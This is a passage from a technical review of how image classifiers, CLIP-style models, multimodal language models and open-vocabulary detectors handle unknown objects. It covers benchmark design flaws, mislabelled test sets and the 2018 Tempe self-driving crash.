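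This suggested that detection could be improved simply by training the classifier better. Vaze and colleagues trained for longer, used more varied altered copies of the training images, and softened the training labels so that the target probability for the correct class was slightly below 100%. On TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, maximum softmax had a published AUROC of 57.7%. Better training raised it to 82.7%, and maximum logit reached 83.0%. The strongest specialised method they retrained in a similar way reached 82.5%, and its average over all six benchmarks was within 0.03 points of maximum logit's. Much of the apparent progress in open-set methods may therefore have come from better-trained classifiers.

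They explained the correlation through *calibration*. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 70% confidence are correct about 70% of the time. The usual training objective would produce perfect calibration given unlimited data. They therefore expected more accurate classifiers to be better calibrated, and better-calibrated ones to be less confident about new classes. The last step is weak because calibration concerns images of known classes. A classifier could be perfectly calibrated on cats, dogs and cars and still label every wolf "dog" with 99% confidence.

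Vaze and colleagues also thought that the existing tests were poor. In one, a classifier trained on vehicles had to reject bees, porcupines and babies, which it might do by responding to colour or texture. For their *Semantic Shift Benchmark* (SSB), they chose unknown classes by how closely they resembled the known ones. For ImageNet, they used WordNet, a tree of concepts in which "elephant" sits below "mammal" and "mammal" below "animal". They ranked candidate classes by the total length of their paths to all thousand known classes, which gave them a thousand closer classes, now usually called SSB-Hard, and a thousand more distant ones, SSB-Easy. For birds, they used 312 labelled attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, and counted an unknown species as harder if it shared more of them with a known one.

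With ResNet-50 and maximum logit, AUROC was 78.7% on the easy unknown ImageNet classes and 72.8% on the hard ones, which resemble the known classes more closely. For birds, it was 88.3% and 79.3%. Increasing the number of unknown ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points. Resemblance therefore matters far more than the number of classes, the only factor in Scheirer and colleagues' openness formula.

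Later work only partly confirmed the correlation. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested a large set of convolutional networks and transformers on a new collection of unknown images. With maximum softmax, the share of unknown images accepted as known fell roughly linearly as accuracy rose. With the best detector for each network, the relationship disappeared, and all the networks trained only on the thousand ImageNet classes did about equally well. Li and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship for maximum softmax among weaker classifiers. Above about 75% accuracy, the results varied more, and the pretraining data mattered more.

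Two more recent comparisons support this. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) covers several families of pretrained transformers and reports that an accuracy advantage of more than 10% often did not bring better detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) holds the design fixed and varies the training. Across 56 versions of ResNet-50, 21 detectors and eight sets of unknown images, higher accuracy did not guarantee better detection. The same was true of four versions of ViT-B/16, though that is a small sample.

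The 2022 result probably still holds for poor classifiers, which tend to be poor detectors too. Among good classifiers, including the large pretrained transformers now in use, accuracy does not reliably predict detection performance.

### What pretraining contributes

The vision transformer in the 2022 study detected unknown classes better than expected from its accuracy. Vaze and colleagues suggested that this was probably because its pretraining had included the supposedly unseen classes. They had taken those classes from a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, which was also the transformer's pretraining dataset.

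However, the main benefit of training on many classes may be that the network learns a wider range of features, rather than that it has already seen the test classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether pretraining on the larger ImageNet was especially helpful for unknown classes that occur in it, and saw no substantial difference between those classes and the rest. Dietterich and Guyer's experiment with 80 additional classes also suggested that training on more classes gives a network a wider range of features.

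The kind of pretraining matters as well as the amount. In the same tests, transformers pretrained with CLIP and then fine-tuned on the ImageNet classes were among the most accurate classifiers, but they were surprisingly poor at detection. A transformer pretrained on labelled images from the larger ImageNet was clearly better at detection.

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a much more encouraging result for near unknowns. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the unknown ones, a detector using a frozen DINOv3-L, a large pretrained transformer, had an AUROC of 94.3%, nearly matching transformers trained further on the known classes. The unknown classes were everyday things such as ships, dogs and trucks, which presumably appeared many times in the pretraining data. The result is therefore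 weaker evidence of how well the detector would recognize as unknown an animal absent from both the known classes and the pretraining data.

Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, came closer to that situation by training a ResNet-50 from scratch on iNat2021, a collection of 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species from the nature website iNaturalist. One classifier learned 745 bird species and another learned 1,501 insect species. They grouped the unknown species by taxonomic distance. The nearest shared a genus with a known species, and the most distant were plants and fungi.

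For unknown species in the same genus as known ones, AUROC was 68.0% for birds and 75.3% for insects. More distantly related species were generally easier to detect, but plants and fungi were harder to reject than distantly related animals, possibly because plants appear in the background of many bird and insect photographs.

Lang and colleagues call the problem with close relatives the "familiarity trap". Features that help the network recognise a whole genus also make an unseen species in that genus look familiar. To weaken those features, they added output layers that tried to predict the genus, family and higher groups, then trained the body of the network to make these predictions worse while still getting the species right. AUROC for the nearest species rose to 69.9% for birds and 76.6% for insects, with almost no change in accuracy. Strengthening this part of the training improved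 detection further but lowered accuracy, until eventually both declined.

This is direct evidence that detection can improve without better classification. However, the gains are small, and the same training made distant unknowns harder to reject. Maximum logit was the best detector for close relatives, but a score that measures how much five separately trained networks disagree outperformed it on the most distant organisms.

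### Known objects in the "unknown" images

Mislabeled test images are a more basic problem for many of these results. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the common "unknown" collections for ImageNet and found that many showed objects from the thousand known classes.

| Collection of "unknown" images | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
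| SSB-Easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-Hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

In some cases, the class names overlap. Places has "hayfield" while ImageNet has "hay", and SSB contains "rainbow lorikeet" although "lorikeet" is a known class. In other cases, a known object appears in the picture, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky or a zebra in a collection of striped textures.

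These mistakes penalise good classifiers. One photograph shows a flying fox, a large bat that is not an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges, a known class, and its high confidence counted as a failure to reject the image. ResNet-50 wrongly labelled the animal a squirrel monkey but had low confidence, so it received credit for a correct rejection. After the researchers removed images with known objects, FPR95 fell by more than half in some cases. It fell further for Mahalanobis distance than for maximum softmax, so the errors had also understated the difference between the detectors. The errors may also have weakened the correlation that Vaze and colleagues measured, particularly on SSB-Easy, though neither team tested this.

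Bitterwolf and colleagues then built a cleaner test, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and inspected every image themselves. The best detector overall was Mahalanobis distance on a pretrained vision transformer, but its results varied widely between classes. It accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals as known, mostly confusing them with sea lions, and 91% of cat-faced spiders, both of which are hard for people too. It also made errors that people would be less likely to make, accepting 84% of doughnuts, which it tended to take for bagels, and 73% of chicken quesadillas, which it took for burritos.

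A transformer trained on the 21,000 classes of the larger ImageNet, which include fur seals, labelled 92% of the fur seal photographs correctly and only 6% as sea lions. The photographs therefore contained enough information to identify the animals, but the detector on the thousand-class network could not use it.

The team also tested artificial images that any detector should reject, such as plain black, white and grey rectangles. ViM on the pretrained transformer accepted every white image and 46% of the grey ones. Maximum softmax, usually the weaker method on photographs, accepted none. This fault matters in practice because an overexposed or covered camera can easily produce such an image. It also means that choosing a detector by its average score on photographs is risky.

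### New classes or new styles?

Even a collection without known objects can give misleading results if it mixes semantic shift with covariate shift, because a detector may get credit for noticing a new class when it has responded only to different lighting or framing. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to separate the two shifts by taking their unknown images from the larger ImageNet, whose photographs were collected in the same way as those of the known classes.

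Most of the work in building the dataset was removing ambiguous classes. The dataset excludes every class above or below a known class in the WordNet tree, such as "frozen dessert", which is above the known class "ice cream". It also excludes all living things, because WordNet handles them inconsistently and has no link between "herbivore" and "cattle", and classes that people can't easily tell apart, such as violas and violins. After about 26 hours of checking by hand, 31,807 images in 637 classes remained.

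Newer detectors had almost no advantage over maximum softmax on these images. Averaged over 13 convolutional networks, AUROC was 79.8% for both maximum softmax and ViM, and the best of the nine detectors reached 80.7%. On OpenImage-O, a collection from a different source, ViM had been 4.3 points ahead of maximum softmax. It may have led there because it responded to differences in how people collected the photographs.

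Other experiments support this suspicion. Yang and colleagues compared sketches of known classes with ordinary photographs of unknown ones. A detector of new classes should score the sketches as more familiar, but AUROC was below the chance level of 50% for maximum softmax (46.4%), ViM (31.8%) and nearest neighbours (26.3%). These three methods tended to score the photographs as more familiar, and the tendency was strongest in the newer ones. Zooming in on one photograph of an ostrich lowered the classifier's confidence only from about 100% to 98%. But ViM, which had scored the original as more familiar than over 99% of the unknown images, scored the zoomed version as more familiar than only 61.6% of them.

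Detectors were also tested on networks with random weights. These networks had learned no classes, so AUROC for separating known from unknown classes should be about 50%. It was about 50% on the ImageNet-OOD images, but some detectors still scored blurred images as unfamiliar, so they evidently respond to blur itself, regardless of what the network has learned.

Maximum logit's AUROC was 0.7 points higher than maximum softmax's because it gave higher scores to known images that the classifier had *mislabelled*. The two methods ranked unknown objects almost identically. To catch mistakes of any kind, a detector should give mislabelled images low scores, and maximum softmax beat every newer detector at that task.

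These experiments have two important limits. They trained only convolutional networks, although feature-based detectors often work better on transformers. They also excluded living things, which removed the wolves and fur seals that include many of the most difficult near unknowns.

Older research on covariate shift mostly measured accuracy without testing rejection. ImageNet-V2 is a second set of test photographs for ImageNet's original thousand classes, and ObjectNet shows household objects at odd angles and in odd places. Classifiers trained on ImageNet are less accurate on both, even for classes they were trained on. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that accuracy under covariate shift rises almost linearly with ordinary accuracy. Improving a classifier's ordinary accuracy is therefore a reasonable way to prepare it for familiar objects in new conditions, but is much less reliable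 for new objects.

### Existing detectors on a vision transformer

The most recent figures come from *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a detector made from readable features and also tests existing detectors on ViT-B/16, with ImageNet as the known classes. In OpenOOD, the shared benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, SSB-Hard and NINCO are near unknowns and iNaturalist is a far one. Each cell gives AUROC followed by FPR95.

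| Detector | SSB-Hard | NINCO | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis | 72.6 / 85.0 | 87.2 / 46.9 | 96.1 / 19.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 71.3 / 84.0 | 86.4 / 48.9 | 96.0 / 20.7 |
| ViM | 70.7 / 89.6 | 85.7 / 60.3 | 97.2 / 11.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 64.9 / 87.3 | 81.7 / 55.7 | 91.3 / 29.1 |
| Maximum logit | 64.2 / 91.5 | 72.4 / 93.0 | 85.3 / 73.0 |
| Energy | 58.8 / 92.3 | 66.0 / 94.2 | 79.3 / 83.6 |

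On the transformer, the four scores that measure distance from the training vectors or their main directions all had a higher AUROC on every test set than the two that use only logits. On ResNet-50, however, maximum logit had an AUROC of 72.5% on SSB-Hard, well above Mahalanobis distance at 46.9%. The transformer's best AUROC on SSB-Hard was almost the same, at 72.6%, as was the 72.8% that Vaze and colleagues reported for ResNet-50 in 2022. Four years of work on detectors had brought very little improvement for this transformer on this test.

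At the FPR95 threshold, which accepts 95% of known images, a detector that assigned scores at random would also accept 95% of unknown images. On SSB-Hard, ViM accepted 89.6% of unknown images and energy accepted 92.3%, so neither did much better than chance.

About 41.6% of SSB-Hard images contain known objects, so some of the images ViM accepted were not really unknown. These errors in the test set make the result look worse than it is, but they don't fully explain it. If ViM accepted every image containing a known object, those images would account for 41.6 of the 89.6 percentage points. The other 48 points would come from the remaining 58.4% of images, so ViM would still have accepted about 82% of the truly unknown images.

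These rates are easier to judge as numbers of images. Suppose a camera takes 10,000 images, 9,500 of known classes and 500 of unknown ones, and an engineer sets ViM's threshold to accept 95% of the known images.

| Result | Unknowns like SSB-Hard | Unknowns like iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown images accepted | 448 | 58 |
| Unknown images caught | 52 | 442 |
| Known images wrongly rejected | 475 | 475 |
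| Share of rejected images that are unknown | 10% | 48% |

If the unknown objects resemble those in SSB-Hard, someone who checks all 527 rejected images will find 52 unknown objects. A random selection of the same size would contain about 26, so the detector helps a little. But 4.7% of the 9,473 accepted images still contain unknown objects, compared with 5% of all images before filtering, so treating the accepted images as safe is almost as risky as not filtering at all.

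If the unknown objects are more like the iNaturalist plants, nearly half of the rejected images are unknown, and fewer than 1% of the accepted ones are. This good result depends on how often unknown objects appear. If only 50 of the 10,000 images were unknown, the same detector would catch about 44 of them and wrongly reject about 498 known images. Only 8% of its rejections would be correct, although its AUROC and FPR95 would be the same.

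A benchmark can show that one detector is better than another on the same images, or that a method fails on transformers, as ASH-S does. It can't give the error rate for a particular camera, because researchers chose the unknown classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues acknowledge this about NINCO, noting that nobody can randomly sample all the concepts a system might encounter. They chose varied and difficult classes, and a different choice would have changed the average, so they recommend publishing results for every class separately. For a camera overlooking a fur seal colony, the 98% acceptance rate for fur seals is much more useful than the average over all 64 classes.

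## Benchmark experiments on models that match images to language

To add horses to a classifier that recognises cats, dogs and cars, engineers have to collect labelled photographs and train a new output. With CLIP, an image-and-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, they only have to type the word "horse". CLIP has two networks, one for images (often a vision transformer) and one for text. Both produce vectors of the same length, so CLIP can compare a picture directly with a phrase.

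OpenAI trained CLIP on images from the web and the text that accompanied them. This training does not require a predefined list of classes. It pulls the vector of each image towards the vector of its own text and pushes it away from the vectors of other texts in the same batch.

To use CLIP as a classifier, an engineer writes down some class names, usually inside a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". This list is the *query set*. The text network turns each phrase into a vector $t_k$, the image network turns the photograph into a vector $v$, and the system computes the cosine similarity of each pair:

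$$s_k=\frac{v\cdot t_k}{\|v\|\,\|t_k\|}$$

The predicted label is the name with the highest similarity to the image. The similarities tend to be close together, so the model divides them by a small constant before applying a softmax to turn them into probabilities. Suppose a photograph of a dog has similarities of 0.27 to "dog", 0.24 to "cat" and 0.18 to "car". With a constant of 0.01, the probabilities are about 95%, 5% and 0.01%.

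The model has learned from an enormous range of pictures, and anyone can change its classes without retraining it. But in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) argue that it still chooses from a fixed list, the query set. If the names are "cat", "dog" and "car", a horse will get one of them, however many horses were in the training data. Suppose the horse's similarities are 0.22 for "dog", 0.19 for "cat" and 0.13 for "car". Each is 0.05 lower than for the picture of a dog, so the differences between them are the same and the softmax again gives "dog" 95%. They therefore define an unknown class as one that is missing from the query set, whether or not it was in the training data.

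### Taking away the right answer

The experiments tested six models, including CLIP, on the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Each model classified every image twice, first with all 1,000 class names in the query set and then with the image's own class removed, so every answer in the second round counted as an error. A useful detector would give high scores to the correct answers from the first round and low scores to all answers from the second.

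The results are given as *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and *recall*, the share of correct answers that the system accepts. When the threshold accepted 95% of the correct answers, precision was between 46.2% and 58.4%, taking the best score for each model, so about half the accepted answers were errors. CLIP, which had the lowest precision, had 31,023 correct answers in the first round. It would have accepted about 29,500 of them along with about 34,300 errors.

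A stricter threshold gets rid of the errors, but also of most of the correct answers. When 95% of accepted answers were correct, recall was between 3.4% and 11.1%. CLIP kept only about 1,050 of its 31,023 correct answers. (The paper's range seems to leave out one model, SigLIP, whose recall it gives as 2.2% in one place and 5.2% in another.)

The test's design partly explains these numbers. Precision depends on how common unknown objects are, and here they made up half the tests. CLIP accepted about 69% of the second-round errors, a figure roughly comparable to FPR95. If only 5% of a camera's images showed unlisted objects, the same threshold would accept about 340 such errors and about 5,600 correct answers in 10,000 images. Precision would then be about 94%, ignoring cases where the model confuses two listed classes. The test is also hard because ImageNet has many closely related classes,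 so CLIP can still choose from many other dog breeds after one is removed.

Some of the answers counted as errors were correct, as in the collections that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes accurate labels. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled 31,250 of the same validation images and found that 37.9% of them showed more than one ImageNet class. ImageNet labels one of these images "sunglasses", although it also shows a T-shirt. If "sunglasses" were removed from the query set, Miller and colleagues' method would count "T-shirt" as wrong even though it is correct.

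Thresholding the raw similarity instead of the probability made detection worse in all five models that allowed the comparison, even though the raw similarity was higher for the dog (0.27) than for the horse (0.22) in the example. For CLIP, AUROC fell from 79.7% to 72.2%. Perhaps some class names match their own pictures less closely than others do, so no single cut-off suits all classes.

Another method adds decoys to the query set and rejects any image that matches one. Miller and colleagues used random strings such as "braxl" as decoys. With 2,500 of them, the ImageBind model made 22,872 errors in the second round instead of 50,000, but its first-round accuracy fell from 76.8% to 68.4%. For CLIP, the decoys mostly caught low-confidence errors, which a confidence threshold would have caught anyway.

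A longer list of class names leaves fewer objects out of the query set, but each added name is another chance of a false match. Miller and colleagues added more and more names from WordNet, choosing classes that were related to ImageNet's but not too closely. As the list grew, accuracy fell and correct answers became harder to separate from open-set errors. Their open-set test always removes the true class, so it doesn't measure the benefit of being able to name more objects. An engineer would have to weigh that benefit against the lost accuracy.

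These scores are historical, since they describe models released between 2021 and 2023. The argument about the query set is less dated because it applies to any system that picks the closest name from a list.

### Naming without a list

A multimodal language model answers questions about an image in words, so it can answer "horse" without being given the name. Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, tested how well this works. They use "open-world" to mean only that the model may answer freely, which differs from Bendale and Boult's open-world recognition.

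Researchers showed 13 publicly available models, none larger than about 8 billion parameters, images from ten datasets and asked what type of object each image contained. Two datasets covered everyday objects and places. Three less conventional ones covered textures, human actions and satellite images. Another three required finer distinctions between kinds of flowers, dishes and pets, and the last two required identifying the exact model of a car or aircraft.

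Free-form answers are hard to grade because whether an answer counts as correct depends on what it is for, which the dataset doesn't record. If a picture of a corgi is labeled "corgi", the answers "dog" and "pet" are true but don't name the breed, while "pug" is false but closer than "sofa". If the same picture is labeled "dog", the answer "corgi" is more informative than the label.

Conti and colleagues used four measures. *Text inclusion* checks whether the label appears word for word in the answer, so "sofa" fails when the label is "couch", but "trash can" passes when the label is "can". *Llama inclusion* uses a small language model, Llama 3.2, to check whether the answer fits the label. *Semantic similarity* compares the vector of the whole answer with that of the label, which lowers the scores of long sentences. *Concept similarity* splits the answer into parts and uses the part closest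 to the label.

Scores depend heavily on the choice of measure, as in the results for Qwen2VL 7B, one of the better models. The first two columns are percentages of answers, and the third is an average similarity out of 100.

| Classes | Text inclusion | Llama inclusion | Concept similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects and places | 46.4 | 78.7 | 76.0 |
| Textures, actions, satellite images | 10.3 | 42.6 | 49.8 |
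| Flowers, food, pets | 34.6 | 64.0 | 62.9 |
| Car and aircraft models | 0.8 | 63.0 | 43.4 |

Almost all answers about cars and aircraft are wrong by text inclusion, but most are right by Llama inclusion. LLaVA-OV 7B had the highest Llama inclusion on these images, 76.7%, and a text inclusion of zero. Text inclusion is too strict here because the car labels include the year of production, while Llama inclusion is too lenient because it can accept "car" as an answer. CLIP chose the right name for 51.7% of the images when given the list of possible names, so the list still helps a great deal if it contains the answer.

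Conti and colleagues combined Llama inclusion with concept similarity to distinguish several kinds of answer. Some were correct but generic, such as "dog" for a pug, and these were especially common on the finer-grained datasets. Others were specific but wrong, such as "pomeranian" for a pug, and still others had little to do with the label. The boundaries depend on a similarity cut-off of 0.6, which the researchers admit is arbitrary.

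The wording of the question caused some of the generic answers. Asking "What type of flower is in this image?" instead of asking about an object converted an average of 12.5% of generic answers into specific ones. Telling the models to be specific made them wrong more often. Telling them to reason step by step helped with confusions between similar classes, raising the share of correct and specific answers by up to 13 points in the Qwen2VL family.

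Many of the answers that seemed unrelated to the label were reasonable descriptions of something else in the picture. An automatic tagging model found the named object in the image for 30% to 60% of the wrong answers, depending on the model tested. As with the sunglasses and the T-shirt, scoring against a single label understates how much the models recognise.

For an unfamiliar object, a correct but generic answer may be the best available. A model that calls an unlisted breed "a dog" avoids the error it would make if it had to choose from a list of breeds. The experiment doesn't show whether the models choose generic words because they don't recognise the breed, since nobody told them to say when they were unsure, and "I don't know" earns no credit on any of the measures.

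Kisel and colleagues graded free answers by using a text encoder to convert each one to the nearest ImageNet class name. On the original labels, GPT-4o scored 70.9% when it answered freely and 75.4% when its prompt listed all thousand names. Qwen3-VL scored 68.7% without the list and 63.9% with it. Correcting the labels raised the free-answer scores to 77.6% for GPT-4o and 76.7% for Qwen3-VL, while a leading supervised transformer stayed at about 90%. Bad labels therefore accounted for part of the multimodal models' apparent weakness.

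When given the list, the models sometimes named something that wasn't on it, and Kisel and colleagues mapped those answers to the nearest listed name too. This is a sensible way to compare accuracy, but it would be a poor design for a camera. If the list contained only cats, dogs and cars, and a model correctly answered "horse", the mapping would change the answer to "dog" and hide the fact that the object wasn't on the list. About 4.3% of the relabelled images showed no ImageNet class. Kisel and colleagues counted any answer to these as correct, so their scores don't measure whether a model can reject images that fit no listed class.

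### Rare, awkward and absent objects

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) built *OODBench* from images whose objects weakly matched their class names. They took ordinary classes from photograph collections and driving datasets, then used CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, to score how well each image matched each class name. A pair became a test case if its similarity was low or another class scored higher. Pairs that both models flagged formed the hard set. These pairs typically show familiar objects at the edge of a scene or in an unusual form.

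The test asks whether the image contains the object, then asks the same question in the negative, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91.95% on ordinary pairs to 65.13% on the hard set, and Gemini's (version unspecified) fell from 91.12% to 63.54%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard set to 73.45% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary pairs to 78.13%.

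Lin and colleagues describe their test as one of semantic unfamiliarity, but elsewhere they call it covariate shift. Covariate shift fits better because the classes are common, so the test provides little evidence about objects that a model can't name. Lower scores are also expected on images that were difficult for two related models. For closed models, the paper's evidence that the images are out of distribution is that accuracy drops, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

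In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 CLIP-like models on 560 phrases for unusual concepts, such as those that are fictional, culturally specific or change over time. A model counted as recognising a concept if the picture's similarity to the phrase exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold separately for each model so that only about 5% of ordinary background images would exceed it for any phrase.

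No model recognised 80% of the full set or 60% of a harder subset. Newer models were not reliably better. On the full set, the average was 73.6% for models from 2022, 62.9% for 2023, 74.6% for 2024 and 72.5% for 2025. The harder subset is less trustworthy because it consists of images that an early version of CLIP matched poorly to their assigned phrase. Some of these are difficult pictures, but others are web search results that don't show the concept, which no model should recognise.

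More powerful multimodal models also make mistakes about which objects are present. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) tests models with questions about objects across several images. The 29 models averaged 36.1% accuracy, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 64.4% and GPT-5 at 63.1%. Newer models have since replaced both, and keeping track of several images is a different problem from recognizing an unfamiliar object.

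*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including Gemini 3. In one example, friends sit on a bed with a pizza, and the question is whether there is a teddy bear. Gemini 3 Flash correctly said there wasn't, but the scene led at least one other model to report one. Single cases like this show that the error still happens but don't measure how often.

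For rare species, *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on birds and on the iNat2021 collection. In its multiple-choice questions, the model must choose one species from a list. If the list always includes the correct species, the task is still closed-set recognition. A simple extension would remove the correct option from half the questions and let the model answer "none of these".

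### Finding objects that nobody has named

*Open-vocabulary detectors* draw boxes around the objects in an image and compare each box with a query set. Miller and colleagues tested seven of them on 4,952 photographs, again removing the names of the classes that were present from the query set. The detectors produced between about 20 and 300 false labels per image, even though most already had a "background" option. Many of these labels had low confidence, but a confidence threshold that kept 95% of the correct detections still left at least three false labels for every correct one.

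Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Open Vocabulary to Open World*, explain that an open-vocabulary detector fails differently on near and far unknowns. If only "dog" is on its list, a wolf (a near unknown) gets the label "dog", while a wheelbarrow (a far unknown) may get no box at all. They added a separate fix for each problem to an existing detector, YOLO-World, without changing its original weights.

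For far unknowns, they built a vector that stands for "some other object". They started from the text vector of the word "object", $w_0$, and subtracted the average direction of the known classes:

$$w_U=w_0-\alpha\,\frac{\bar w}{\|\bar w\|}$$

Here $\bar w$ is the mean of the known classes' text vectors and $\alpha$ sets how much to subtract. The subtraction is meant to stop the new vector from also matching known objects. For near unknowns, they trained a small module for each known class that draws examples of that class towards an anchor point. If a box labelled "dog" lies far from every anchor, the system relabels it "unknown".

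On a standard benchmark, the share of unknown objects that the detector found and marked as unknown rose from 16.6% to 73.5%, with no loss on the known classes. On a harder benchmark of driving scenes, that share rose from 2.1% to 45.5%, and the number of unknown objects mislabeled as known fell from 12,316 to 1,724. Both parts were necessary. The "other object" vector alone found 24.5% of the unknown objects but increased the number mislabeled as known to 18,241, while the anchors alone found 28.8% and mislabeled 1,653.

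The system can also complete Bendale and Boult's cycle. Once people have labelled a new class, it trains a vector and an anchor module for that class and leaves the existing ones unchanged, so it needs no old images and doesn't forget earlier classes. In the experiments, the labels came from the benchmark.

This is progress towards open-world recognition, but more than half of the unknown objects in the driving scenes still went unmarked. The recall figures also don't show how many "unknown" boxes contained nothing of interest, which would matter to anyone who had to check them.

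### Has the model already seen it?

In most of these tests, the "unknown" objects are ones such as dogs and T-shirts, which almost certainly appear in the training data of a model trained on the web. Lin and colleagues object to calling such classes unknown. They consider it impossible to define, let alone verify, a class that is new to the model, because web text has no fixed set of categories. Luo and colleagues similarly point out that a model may be able to recognise a concept that is missing from a label list. On this view, removing "horse" from the query set artificially handicaps the model, and a fair test would ask it to name what is in the image.

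Miller and colleagues reply that a deployed system has to give correct answers. If a farm camera reports a horse as a dog, it doesn't help the farmer that the training data included thousands of horses. This seems right about the error, but the objection still matters for the remedy. If the model can already recognize horses, an engineer can add "horse" to the query set or let the model answer freely. If it can't, changing the query set won't help, and someone has to collect photographs. Adding the word also requires the engineer to think of horses in advance, and errors often involve objects that nobody anticipated.

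Interpreting a model's answer requires knowing what the model was trained on, and the developers of most leading models don't publish that. If a model misnames a rare orchid, its training data may have contained no pictures of that orchid, or hundreds labeled with a different name, or the test photograph may be poor. A correct answer is just as hard to interpret, because the model may have memorized that photograph and its caption during training.

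Comparing classes inside and outside a known training set only partly solves this. *Fine-R1* (2026) presents a multimodal model with additional training on fine-grained classes. When it answered freely, text inclusion was 78.3% for the categories in that training and 42.9% for others. Unfamiliarity apparently doesn't explain the whole gap, because LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a general model in the same comparison, also scored much lower on the second group (6.7% against 18.2%), which suggests those categories are harder to name. Nobody knows how many of them were in either model's original training data.

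Lang and colleagues trained from scratch on birds and insects, which avoids the difficulty but isn't practical for a model that needs training data from much of the web. Kisel and colleagues kept their corrected labels unpublished, so models can't have learned them, but the images have been public for years. Photographs of objects that didn't exist when training ended would be a cleaner test until newer models train on them.

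An engineer can still compare two models, each with its own query set or prompt, on the same images. But this won't show how either model would handle new objects, because without the training data nobody can tell which test objects, if any, were new to the model.

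## What records from deployed systems show

Unlike the unknown objects in a benchmark, those that a car or wildlife camera encounters are not chosen in advance. Accident reports, recall filings and field data sometimes show what happened as a result. Several of the systems described below are not vision transformers, and one relied mainly on lasers, but their records still show how a wrong or unstable label affects the rest of a system.

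### The Tempe crash of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), remains one of the most detailed public accounts of a recognition failure.

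The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". The "other" label meant unknown, an output that an ordinary classifier lacks. The software predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

Two design choices made these predictions unreliable. The software stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever the object's label changed. It also assigned no goal to objects labeled "other" and treated them as stationary, so it ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

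| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, which measures distance with lasers) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
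| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time. After each new label, the software treated her as an object it had just detected, with no record of movement. When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict a moving path, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a car or bicycle would, not across it. At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her as if she were stationary. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's path and that plan no longer worked.

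The software then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added out of concern about false alarms. The software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The "other" label first appeared 5.2 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. At that speed, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres within the software's braking limits, ignoring any reaction delay. An "unknown" label offers little protection if the planning software treats unknown objects as stationary.

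Whether she belonged to an unknown class is less clear. Pedestrians and bicycles were both on the list, and the timeline doesn't show whether the training data included people walking with bicycles. The NTSB attributed the missing "pedestrian" label to a design that did not account for jaywalkers. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, went further and reported that the car did not stop because nobody had programmed it to react to jaywalkers. That explanation is incomplete because, according to the NTSB, the software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk if it had consistently labelled them a pedestrian. The lost tracking history and the suppressed braking also mattered.

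The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, but its engineers already knew the accident in detail when they made that estimate.

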